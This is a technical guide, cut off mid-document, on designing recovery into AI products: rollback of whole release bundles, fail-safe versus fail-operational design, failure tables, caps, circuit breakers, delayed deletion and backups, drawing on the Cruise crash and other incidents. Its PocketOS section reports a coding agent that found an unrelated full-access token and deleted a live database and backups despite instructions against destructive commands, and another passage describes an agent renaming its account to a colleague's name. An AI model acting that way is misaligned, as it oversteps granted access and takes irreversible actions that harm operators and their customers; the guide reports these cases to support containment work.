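# Designing Recovery into AI Products: Overrides, Rollback of Harmful Updates and Reduced-Function Modes

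## What recovery means in an AI product

An AI product is software or a machine that relies on a trained model for part of its work. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants, robotaxis and programs that read medical scans. Any such product will sometimes make mistakes, get worse after an update, or lose a service it depends on. Recovery is everything that limits the harm and restores acceptable service after a fault. It includes a robot's stop button, an engineer's ability to bring back last week's version, a refund for a wrong payment, and a simpler service that keeps running while half the system is down. Most of these ideas come from older fields such as telephony, aviation and web services, and they also apply to AI products, though some apply poorly.

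### The parts of an AI product

Very few people use an AI model on its own. The model is the large file of learned numbers (weights) that training produces, and it is what people usually have in mind when they say "the AI got it wrong." In a product, the developer puts a system prompt before each conversation, a standing instruction that users normally don't see. Default settings control things like how long the model reasons before it answers. Many products search a store of documents and add what they find to the model's input, which engineers call retrieval. Many also keep a memory of earlier exchanges and let the model call tools, such as a calendar or a payment service. Filters screen inputs and outputs. All of this runs on serving hardware and over network links, and some products also use human staff who answer questions or approve actions out of the user's sight. *From Standalone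 LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) surveys these "compound AI systems" and lists mismatched interfaces, inconsistent data formats and weak error handling among the causes of their failures.

A fault in any of these parts can look to users like a stupid or badly behaved model. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model's weights. The first lowered the default reasoning effort to shorten waits, and Anthropic reversed it after 34 days. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. For 15 days, the agent kept working in those sessions while losing the record of why it had chosen its steps.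 The third added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers, which made the code worse for four days.

Hardware and filters produce the same confusion. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and found faulty chips that produced gibberish responses and content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless prompts. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned a public collection of failed agent runs (an agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps). In 26 of 58 runs of one system, an outside provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written, and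 the collection's labels mostly attributed the failure to some other agent.

The retrieval data can be at fault too. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a scheduled job that rebuilt a company's search index with a new encoder, the component that turns text into numbers so that software can match similar passages. Users' queries still went through the old encoder, so the search returned irrelevant documents. The model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

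An AI product also includes the staff who help run it, and their mistakes can make it fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an example in its preliminary findings. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that had its stop arms out. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding, but there was no crash.

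A team able to restore only the model's weights could not have reversed any of these faults. It needs to be able to restore the whole release bundle, which is every versioned part that determines behaviour: weights, prompts, defaults, tools, filters, retrieval data and serving code. Even the bundle leaves out network links, other companies' services and people, none of which has an earlier version to restore.

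### Prevention and recovery

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the standard vocabulary. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's internal state, and a failure occurs when the service departs from what it should be. With the rebuilt index, the mismatched encoder was the fault, the irrelevant documents were the error, and the wrong answer on a user's screen was the failure. In the paper's terms, prevention keeps faults out, and tolerance keeps a fault that is already present from becoming a failure. Recovery here covers tolerance and also what happens after a failure has reached people.

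Recovery measures can be set up long before anything goes wrong. A developer may cap an agent's payments in advance, but the cap counts as recovery because it does nothing until a fault occurs, whereas testing before release is prevention.

Prevention does not catch every failure. The bug that kept clearing Claude Code's reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and the company's own staff using the product. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a personal assistant defended by 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks. The checks in place at the time would not have fully caught any of the 15 incidents reviewed, though guards added afterwards would block most repeats. Wu studied only failures that had slipped through, so this result overstates the weakness of testing, but it is still a good reason to spend on recovery as well as prevention.

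The main forms of recovery are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose a shop's AI assistant starts sending refunds to the wrong customers after an update.

- Containment is a limit set in advance on what one error can affect. A cap on refunds per hour bounds the loss before anyone has noticed it.
- Correction happens one output at a time: a clerk sees a wrong refund on the screen and rejects it. That is an override, a person's act of rejecting, correcting, pausing, stopping or taking over.
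- Rollback returns the product to an earlier recorded version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users.
- Undoing deals with refunds already paid. The shop can't erase a payment, so it asks for the money back, which is a compensating action.
- A reduced-function mode keeps the assistant answering questions about opening hours while people handle the refunds.

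None of these does the work of another. A perfect rollback stops new wrong refunds and recovers none of the old ones.

### How much harm a fault does

A rough estimate needs one multiplication:

people harmed = uses per hour × share harmed × hours until contained

If a hypothetical product has 100,000 uses an hour and an update makes 0.5% of them harmful, the update causes 500 harmful uses an hour. If the company takes 72 hours to contain the fault, the total is 36,000. Halving the hourly use, the harmful share or the containment time would halve that total. A company can reduce the harmful share by giving an update to a few users first (a staged release), but once a fault has spread, it can usually limit the harm only by containing the fault sooner.

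Those hours divide into noticing, deciding and acting. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a guide to reliability work at Google, uses two intervals, the time until a human learns of the problem and the time from then until users are content again. It is useful to split the second interval into deciding and acting, because delays in each have different causes. Suppose the invented company spent 60 of its 72 hours noticing, 10 deciding and 2 acting. Rolling back twice as fast would spare 500 people, while noticing twice as fast would spare 15,000.

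Anthropic's incidents include delays in noticing a problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the fix. In August 2025 a routing fault began sending some requests to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, early complaints were hard to tell from ordinary variation in user feedback, and the company opened an investigation only late in the month. When Anthropic lowered a default in 2026, users objected soon afterwards, but the company tried notices and a clearer settings menu before reversing the change, so it spent most of the 34 days deciding. The routing fix also took time to carry out. Anthropic deployed it on September 4 and finished the rollout to its own platforms and Google's cloud by September 16.

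Sachto argues that rolling back a change, or diverting traffic to a healthy region, usually helps users much sooner than releasing a patch, even though the underlying cause remains. Rolling back is faster partly because a team can decide to withdraw a change without first understanding the fault it introduced.

The formula is crude because it assumes that a fault affects a constant share of requests. The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, after an unrelated change in how the company spread its traffic, so a careful estimate adds up the harmful uses hour by hour. The formula also counts every harmful use as a different person. Routing in that incident was "sticky", meaning that a user sent to a wrong server tended to stay there, so the fault affected fewer people than the request count suggests, but each of them more often. The formula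 also gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a dangerous dose, and it stops counting at containment, when 36,000 people may still need a correction or a refund.

### Why AI makes recovery harder

When ordinary software fails, it often crashes or returns an error code, which sets off an alarm. AI products often fail by producing a fluent but wrong answer. Paul and Nandy found this kind of silent degradation in 51% of the 150 incidents they collected, and it took an average of 4.2 days to detect, against 12 minutes for a crash. At a hypothetical rate of 500 people an hour, 100 people would be affected before a crash was detected, and about 50,000 before silent degradation was. *FailureAtlas* (2026) attributes the problem to monitoring designed for the web, where a success code shows that a reply was sent but not whether it did the job.

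Recovery is harder when a tool fails without returning an error. *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) sent deliberately altered queries to commercial services from 27 vendors. Services that stated their input rules in machine-checkable form returned an error in all 111 cases. Where the rules were only in prose, 44 of 61 bad queries got a normal-looking reply, which an agent can't distinguish from a search that found nothing. When twelve models used these services in ordinary tasks, they detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41% of cases, they wrongly told the user there was nothing to find. Moving the permitted terms into the machine-readable description reduced the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89 without changing the model.

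In Wu's study, a logging bug put error messages where the assistant's model expected news, and the model wrote up a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and delivered it as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, and detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair. The study covered one system with one operator. Chen and colleagues saw something similar on a larger scale at Microsoft, where people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, against 13.7% for other cloud services, though nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

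Randomness is another difficulty. A language model normally draws each next word from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get different answers when nothing is broken. Other software has intermittent faults too, but there the inconsistency is itself a symptom. One of the 2025 faults at Anthropic sometimes dropped the most likely word from the list, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In the invented case, where 0.5% of uses go wrong at random, an engineer who runs 100 trials has a 61% chance of seeing no fault. It takes about 600 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and at least as many to be reasonably sure that a fix worked.

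Engineers also can't fix a model's behavior by correcting a faulty line of code. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that began with an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, whose training had rewarded metaphors about creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses given without the personality, probably in part because text written by the models was used in later training. By the time OpenAI found the cause, its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, so the company added an instruction to that model's prompt in its coding product as a stopgap. This habit was harmless, but a harmful one would leave the same options: suppress it with a prompt, retrain the model, or return to an older model, which may have a milder form of the same habit.

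Finally, agents change systems that the developer doesn't control. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a file was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for 81 turns. Returning the agent to a checkpoint, a saved state from which it can resume, would not change the account's name back. Retries are also risky. A payment service can recognise a repeated request by its idempotency key, a unique label, but an agent writes the request afresh each time, so the label may not match and the service may take the payment twice.

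Wang and colleagues used an AI model to classify 95 other failed runs. By its classification, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action involved a shared or outside system, so restoring the agent's state would probably be enough less often for agents that handle real accounts.

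### Fail-safe and fail-operational

The right response to a fault depends first on whether the product may stop. A fail-safe system stops in a safe state. The glossary entry *fail safe* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a way of ending a system's functions that prevents damage to specified data, property and life. For example, when the flame goes out on a gas hob with a flame sensor, a valve shuts off the gas.

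A fail-operational system must keep performing its essential function after a failure. Car brakes have two separate hydraulic circuits, so the driver can still stop if one leaks. The requirement usually has limits. IADC Lexicon's *Fail-operational*, which takes its definition from a standard for offshore gangways, covers a single failure. In aviation, Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition* describes an aircraft that can still complete an automatic landing after a failure close to the ground, but with a lower grade of protection from the landing system for the rest of the descent.

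A writing assistant can be fail-safe with little disruption, since its user can keep typing after it shuts down. A robotaxi at speed can't switch off its steering, so it must be able to keep steering after a fault. Both designs depend on detecting the fault. A gas hob can do this because its sensor cools when the flame dies. A chatbot that answers from the wrong documents produces no such signal, so a shutdown rule triggered by error messages will leave it running.

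## Choosing the safe response to each failure

A single product can need both designs. A program that refills prescriptions can stop answering questions about opening hours with little harm, but patients still need their medicine. So before building any recovery measure, a team lists the ways each function can fail. For each failure, it records in a table how the failure would show, how soon harm follows, whether anyone can reverse the harm, which response is safe, how long that response stays safe, and who or what triggers it. Engineers call this a failure mode and effects analysis, though many versions have no column for the time limit.

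### A worked example

The refill assistant in this table and its figures are invented. It reads patients' records and drafts 400 refills a day. It orders the routine ones from a pharmacy without human approval, and clinicians decide the rest.

| Function and failure | How it shows | Harm follows | Reversible? | Safe response | Safe for | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting: wrong dose | Dose differs from the last prescription | At the first dose | Only until the patient takes it | Hold this refill and ask a clinician | Until the patient's tablets run out | Automatic dose comparison, or anyone who reads the draft |
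| Drafting: silent drop in quality after an update | No error; clinicians reject 5% of sampled drafts instead of 2% | Within days | Partly, once staff trace the patients | Order nothing without a clinician's approval; roll back the update | 2 days of overtime | Daily audit of a sample |
| Reading: allergy record unavailable | An error, or a list that is wrongly empty | At the first dose | Often not | Treat missing data as "unknown" and ask a clinician | Until the patient's tablets run out | Software, on any blank record |
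| Ordering: connection lost mid-order | No confirmation from the pharmacy | When tablets run out, or when a repeated order doubles the supply | Until the pharmacy hands over the medicine | Find out whether the order arrived before sending it again | 4 hours, then phone | Timer, after 10 minutes |
| Approval: no clinician answers | Held refills pile up | When tablets run out | Missed doses, no | Pass the refill to a duty pharmacist | Until the pharmacist's shift ends | Timer, after 4 hours |
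| Everything: the assistant shuts down | The queue stops moving | When the first patient runs out | Missed doses, no | Staff handle refills by hand | 1.6 to 8 days | A monitor that runs outside the assistant |

A response prevents harm only if detection and action together take less time than the failure takes to cause harm. A silent drop in quality is the hardest failure to catch in time. Such faults took days to detect in Paul and Nandy's incidents, and by then some patients would be taking the wrong medicine. The team can audit drafts every day, or hold each non-urgent order for a day so that auditors see it first. A wrongly empty allergy list is nearly as hard to catch, because it looks like the record of a patient with no allergies. The software can distinguish the two only if clinicians must enter "none known" instead of leaving the field blank.

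The time limit for a shutdown takes a short calculation. Suppose staff can process 150 refills a day by hand, in order of arrival, while 400 arrive. The backlog grows by 250 a day, and the time until the first patient runs out is:

safe time = days of medicine left when ordering × 400 ÷ (400 − 150)

If everyone orders with five days of medicine left, the manual service is safe for 8 days. Patients who order with one day left start to run out after 1.6 days. Staff can extend these times by handling the most urgent refills first, but to do that they need a queue that shows how much medicine each patient has left, which the team must build before the outage.

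### When stopping does harm

The refill assistant can't simply stop, and neither can many other products. A general chatbot can stop at any moment, and most of its users lose only time. An insulin pump should stop if it is delivering too much, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours, so the stop needs an alarm and a time limit. A car that stops on a motorway obstructs traffic approaching at full speed. If a hospital system that warns nurses about deteriorating patients stops without notice, the lack of warnings looks the same as it would if every patient were stable. Stopping it is safe only if the nurses know it has stopped and go back to checking patients themselves.

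### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the formal term for the stop is a minimal risk condition. J3016, SAE International's standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition", as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026). A person or the automated system can bring the vehicle into this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The manoeuvre used to reach it is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

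The name implies more safety than the definition requires, because the definition sets no upper limit on the remaining risk. Brettin and colleagues therefore reserve "safe state" for a state without unreasonable risk, and a stopped car may not meet that standard. Some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. Under their assumptions, that fallback was unsafe.

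The safety of a stop depends partly on where the car stops. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) compares stops in a lane and on the hard shoulder, on motorways and on slower roads. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually the most dangerous, because passing traffic is so much faster than the stationary car. On a city street, the difference in speed is smaller and other drivers are more used to stopped cars. A shoulder that was acceptable at first may become unsafe as traffic changes, but moving off again is also risky because other drivers expect the car to stay put. A remote operator may have to choose between leaving the car where it is, returning it to traffic and letting it drive to an exit with reduced function, and sometimes none of these is acceptable. The comparison is based on Kröger and Brettin's reasoning and on workshops with up to eight participants, not on measured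 risks.

A stop can also put people outside the car at risk. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects news reports and official records of stops that went wrong. In one 2026 case, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance until responders steered the car away. These cases can't show how often such stops happen, and the official count may not either. *ADS* (2026), a comment by the standards body SAE on draft UN rules, notes that companies don't have to report a stop solely because the car made it in an unsafe place.

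### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless car's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The pedestrian had entered a crossing against the signal and paused in front of a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

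The fullest account is the investigation Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical appendix by the engineering consultancy Exponent. These events come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combined the investigation's scattered timelines into one.

| Seconds from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; a brake command now would still avoid contact |
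| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect, with the car already moving |
| 5.8 | Unequal wheel speeds put the car into a "degraded state" |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

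After a collision, the car's software either stopped the car and kept it there or pulled it over to the outermost lane, depending on what the car had hit, where on its body, and how severely. The pedestrian's tracked position didn't match her real one, so the software recorded a side impact and selected the pull-over response. Its trouble classifying her didn't affect that choice, because it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed still, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for a better place to stop. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

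Cruise's managers also responded badly. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging, but their connections kept failing and they did not mention it aloud. Engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer refused, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later.

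Cruise told the US road-safety regulator in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), that the defect could recur when a car hit a pedestrian lying low in its path. The recall covered 950 copies of software produced over the previous two years. The remedy was an update, and Cruise wrote that the car would have stayed still on October 2 with the update installed.

The investigators interviewed no regulators, and Cruise published Exponent's appendix with heavy redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume both documents present the company as favorably as possible. Even so, they establish that the fallback caused the dragging.

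### Preconditions for a fallback

A fallback action such as pulling over can hurt people, so it needs its own hazard analysis and its own preconditions, which must be true before it starts. In practice, "pull over" gets its own rows in the table, like an ordinary function.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of hazard analysis, is well suited to choosing safe responses. For each action, the team works out what happens if the product fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long. The Cruise pullover had three of these problems. The car moved with a person underneath it. It moved 0.05 seconds after stopping, before any remote worker could have looked. It could also have continued for up to 100 feet.

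Koopman concludes from the same crash that a car should not move after a collision unless the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous. If it isn't, the car should wait briefly for remote staff. In this case they connected within five seconds, so the wait would have been short. Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars move so quickly because of public anger over robotaxis that had stopped and blocked streets that summer. Those blockages were a real problem, but waiting a few more seconds in a city lane would hardly have added to it. Waiting is much more dangerous in a motorway lane, so a team might reasonably set a different default there.

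Some safe responses depend on conditions that must be in place before anything fails. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that meets roadworks it wasn't designed to handle, so a remote driver takes over. If the connection then drops, the remote driver can't stop the car safely, and the automated system may not be able to either, because it is outside the conditions it was built for. They would therefore allow remote driving only where a dedicated on-board system can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Kröger and Brettin suggest a similar limit for automated driving, under which a car would stay off roads where its emergency stop would leave it at unacceptable risk, even if it could drive them well. Such a limit always reduces the company's service area, although the protection will rarely be needed.

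The refill assistant's fallbacks have preconditions too. Resending an order is safe only if the first one didn't arrive. Rolling back an update requires an earlier version that can still read current records, and handing refills to clinicians requires enough clinicians on duty.

### Failures nobody listed

A table of failures covers only those someone thought of. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a car might need to stop, and one is a combination of events "beyond imagination", which is realistic but gives an engineer nothing to design for. Koopman recounts that Cruise staff used the words "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through a crash like this one, so even a longer table might well have left it out.

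One option is to base the response on which needed capability has been lost, whatever the cause. Cruise's cars already did this for mechanical and software malfunctions, with five degraded states ranked by how well the car could still drive. In the mildest, the car kept operating until the end of the day. In the second, it finished its trip under tighter limits and returned for repair. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, it had lost part of its main driving system and slowed gradually while avoiding places like junctions. In the fifth, it had lost the whole system and stopped quickly in its lane.

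This scheme ended the dragging. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the investigation, the car's systems flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. The sensor was fine, and the readings differed because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg. Stopping was still the right response, because a car should stop whenever its systems can't determine what its wheels are doing, whatever the cause. That rule helped the pedestrian without requiring engineers to foresee that someone could be trapped.

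However, the car had already been dragging the woman for about four seconds when the rule took effect, and it took three more to stop. Cruise defined its degraded states by malfunctions, and losing track of a person the car had just hit didn't count as one. Like a list of causes, a list of capabilities can have gaps, although it is shorter and easier to check. It should include the information the product needs as well as the actions it must perform.

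For the refill assistant, two such capabilities are having the patient's current record and being able to confirm what the pharmacy received. If either is missing, the assistant places no order, whether the cause is an expired password, a flooded data centre or something the team didn't foresee. Drafting correctly is another, but no sensor measures it, so the team still needs the daily audit. Planning for specific causes is still useful when they call for a better response than the general one. If the audit shows that quality fell right after an update, the team can roll it back instead of leaving clinicians to approve 400 refills a day.

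## Limiting what an error can reach

Most of the safe responses in the refill assistant's table start only after a person or system detects the failure. Until then, only containment limits the harm. Containment measures have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong, so a team has to decide which are worth using. A good test case is an April 2026 incident in which an AI agent deleted a company's live database.

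### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the product for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

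According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets software give a service commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. With one command and no confirmation step, the agent deleted the volume that held the live data, along with the backups stored with it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

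The newest backup Crane could still reach was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and its customers could work again, but with large gaps in their records. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a "30-hour outage", but the 30 hours is how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his account. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported his announcement on Monday, April 27, that Railway had recovered the data.

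In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed for Railway that the agent had found a token on the user's machine, that the token carried the widest access Railway offers, and that the API deleted the volume immediately with no way to undo it. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems, already held such deletions for 48 hours.

The two accounts differ on tokens and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane believed the backups had been deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them "look unavailable" and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for all its customers, but doesn't say which copy Railway restored from.

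Crane is the only source for the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated that explanation after the deletion, so it's weak evidence of the cause. Crane also says the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them. If so, the prohibition didn't work, and an instruction in a prompt shouldn't count as containment.

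Railway then changed its API to delay volume deletions by 48 hours, and announced the change on May 1 in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). It also delayed backup deletions and promised to make each token's level of access clearer.

### Permissions and environments

A narrow permission covers only the actions and data that a task needs. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the loss, but Railway didn't offer one. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, pointed out that even the narrowest Railway token could do anything within one environment. A token for changing the live product's domains could therefore also delete its data.

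Other services have similar gaps. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) explains that credentials for the database service Prisma Postgres can't be read-only or limited to certain tables. In such cases, a team can put a small program between the agent and the service. For the refill assistant, that program would accept only orders that match an existing prescription. The agent must not be able to read the powerful credential that the program uses.

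The main drawback is upkeep, because somebody has to work out what each task needs and revise the list when the task changes. If the limits are too tight, people remove them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Some tools ran commands in a sandbox, an area with restricted access, which blocked legitimate tests and builds. The tools then offered to rerun each failed command outside the sandbox, and the repeated offers drove users to turn it off. Lists of forbidden commands did little better, since an agent that can't delete a file with one command can use another. Rules work better when they protect the file itself, whichever command the agent uses.

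Separate test and live environments are meant to keep experiments away from real data. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent working there could read a credential for the live one. Keeping that credential off the machine would have prevented the loss. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) reported that the same confusion happened again in July 2026, when an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data.

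Fully separating test systems from live ones requires separate accounts and credentials as well as separate copies of the data. The team has to pay for a second set of systems and keep it similar enough to the live set for test results to apply there. Invented patient records can be lost without harm, but they may lack the oddities that make a model fail on real ones.

### Caps and circuit breakers

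A rate cap limits how much a product can do in a given time. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted files at that speed, about 466 a second. A cap of 100 deletions a minute would have limited the loss to a few hundred files.

A cap has to limit the quantity that determines the harm. Neither a spending cap nor a limit on the number of commands would have helped at PocketOS, where a single command did all the damage by deleting data, but a limit on the amount of data deleted could have blocked it. For payments, a limit on each transaction isn't enough, because an agent can split a large payment into small ones. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this splitting always succeeded unless there was also a limit on the total over a period, which stopped it every time.

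Caps also block legitimate work. If 900 refills arrive after a holiday, a cap set for 400 a day will hold up more than half of them. Staff need a quick way to raise the cap, and the assistant must not have access to that control.

A circuit breaker cuts off a component after a set number of faults. It usually sits between a product and a service the product calls. Microsoft describes three states for it, named after those of an electrical circuit. The thresholds here are defaults from Resilience4j, a Java software library. Reflectoring's *Implementing a Circuit Breaker with Resilience4j* lists the failure rate and call counts, and Resilience4j's documentation gives the waiting time.

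- Closed is the normal state. Calls go through while the breaker counts failures, and it opens if at least 50% of recent calls fail. It needs at least 100 calls before it can calculate that rate.
- While open, the breaker refuses every call at once. The product can switch to its fallback without waiting for an answer, and the failing service gets a rest. This lasts at least 60 seconds.
- The breaker then becomes half-open and lets 10 trial calls through. If fewer than half fail, it closes and normal service resumes. Otherwise it opens again.

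Different products need different settings. Helidon's *CircuitBreaker (faulttolerance) Configuration*, for another Java library, lists defaults of a 60% failure rate and a five-second wait. Either wait may suit a busy website, but a minimum of 100 calls is far too high for the refill assistant. At 400 orders a day, the pharmacy connection could fail for a quarter of a day's orders before the breaker reacted. The team might instead open the breaker after 5 failures in the last 10 orders, wait 10 minutes, and then try one order whose status it can check. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* also recommends letting administrators force a breaker open or closed, which is useful when staff learn of a fault before it has caused enough errors to open it.

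A breaker can catch fluent wrong answers by counting human rejections instead of error messages, though small samples make it imprecise. Suppose the assistant stops ordering automatically whenever clinicians have rejected at least 4 of the last 50 drafts they sampled. If an update made 20% of drafts bad, a sample of 50 would trip the breaker 99% of the time. If the rate rose from the usual 2% to 5%, as in the table, the breaker would trip only 24% of the time. It would also trip on about 2% of samples when nothing had changed. The breaker is therefore useful against severe faults, but the daily audit is still needed to find mild ones.

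Anthropic limits an agent's independence in a similar way. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), if the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval. A circuit breaker would not have helped at PocketOS, because there was no run of faults to count and Railway's API treated the deletion as a valid request.

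### Delayed deletion and independent backups

With delayed deletion, a service removes a deleted item from use but keeps it for a set period. A 48-hour delay would have reduced the PocketOS loss to a short outage, because Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes, which would have left plenty of time to restore the volume.

The delay must apply to every route by which someone can delete data. Railway had built it into the dashboard but left it out of the API, which an agent is more likely to use. The delay also fails if the agent can end it early. Roboflow, which makes tools for building image-recognition models, keeps deleted projects in a trash folder for 30 days. Its documentation page *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* explains that users can also empty the trash immediately, and that administrators can control who may delete or restore each kind of item. The delay doesn't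 protect data from an agent that has permission to empty the trash. Keeping deleted data also takes storage and may conflict with privacy rules, since a person who asks a company to erase their data may not want it kept for another month.

Delayed deletion doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 44% involved writing to files and 39% involved deleting them. Recovering overwritten data requires an earlier version or a backup.

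A backup helps only if the error can't reach it too. PocketOS needed a copy in a different account, under credentials the agent couldn't find. If that copy had been made daily, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, and Crane could have restored the data on Friday without waiting for Railway. Coding projects often have the same weakness. Git, the program most developers use to keep earlier versions of their code, stores that history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete along with the code. Among the reports whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about disasters than about easy recoveries.

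The team must also keep backups for longer than a fault might go unnoticed. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days and weekly ones for 27, according to its *Backups* page. The faulty search index in Paul and Nandy's example went unnoticed for nine days. If a fault corrupted stored records for that long, every daily copy would contain the damage, and the team would need a weekly one. Keeping more copies costs money and creates more places from which private data can leak.

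### Separation between customers

A company can also keep each customer's data and programs separate from other customers', so that an error in one account doesn't spread. PocketOS's customers appear to have shared the deleted database, since Crane describes all of them doing emergency work by hand. Giving each rental business its own volume would have limited the loss from that one command to one business. But further commands could still have harmed the others, because the same token could delete every volume.

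An attack on Railway in October 2026 shows how separation can fail. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, explain that the company prepared different customers' software on shared virtual machines, with barriers between them. An attacker got partly through a barrier and read a credential intended only for that preparation work. Another internal system also accepted the credential, which let the attacker read some other customers' passwords and keys. Railway says at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, were affected. This attack was deliberate, but an AI agent looking for a way around an obstacle could use the same weakness. To limit a credential to one task, all systems not needed for that task must reject it. Giving each customer a separate machine is safer, but it costs more because many of the machines will often be idle.

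### Confirmations and approval fatigue

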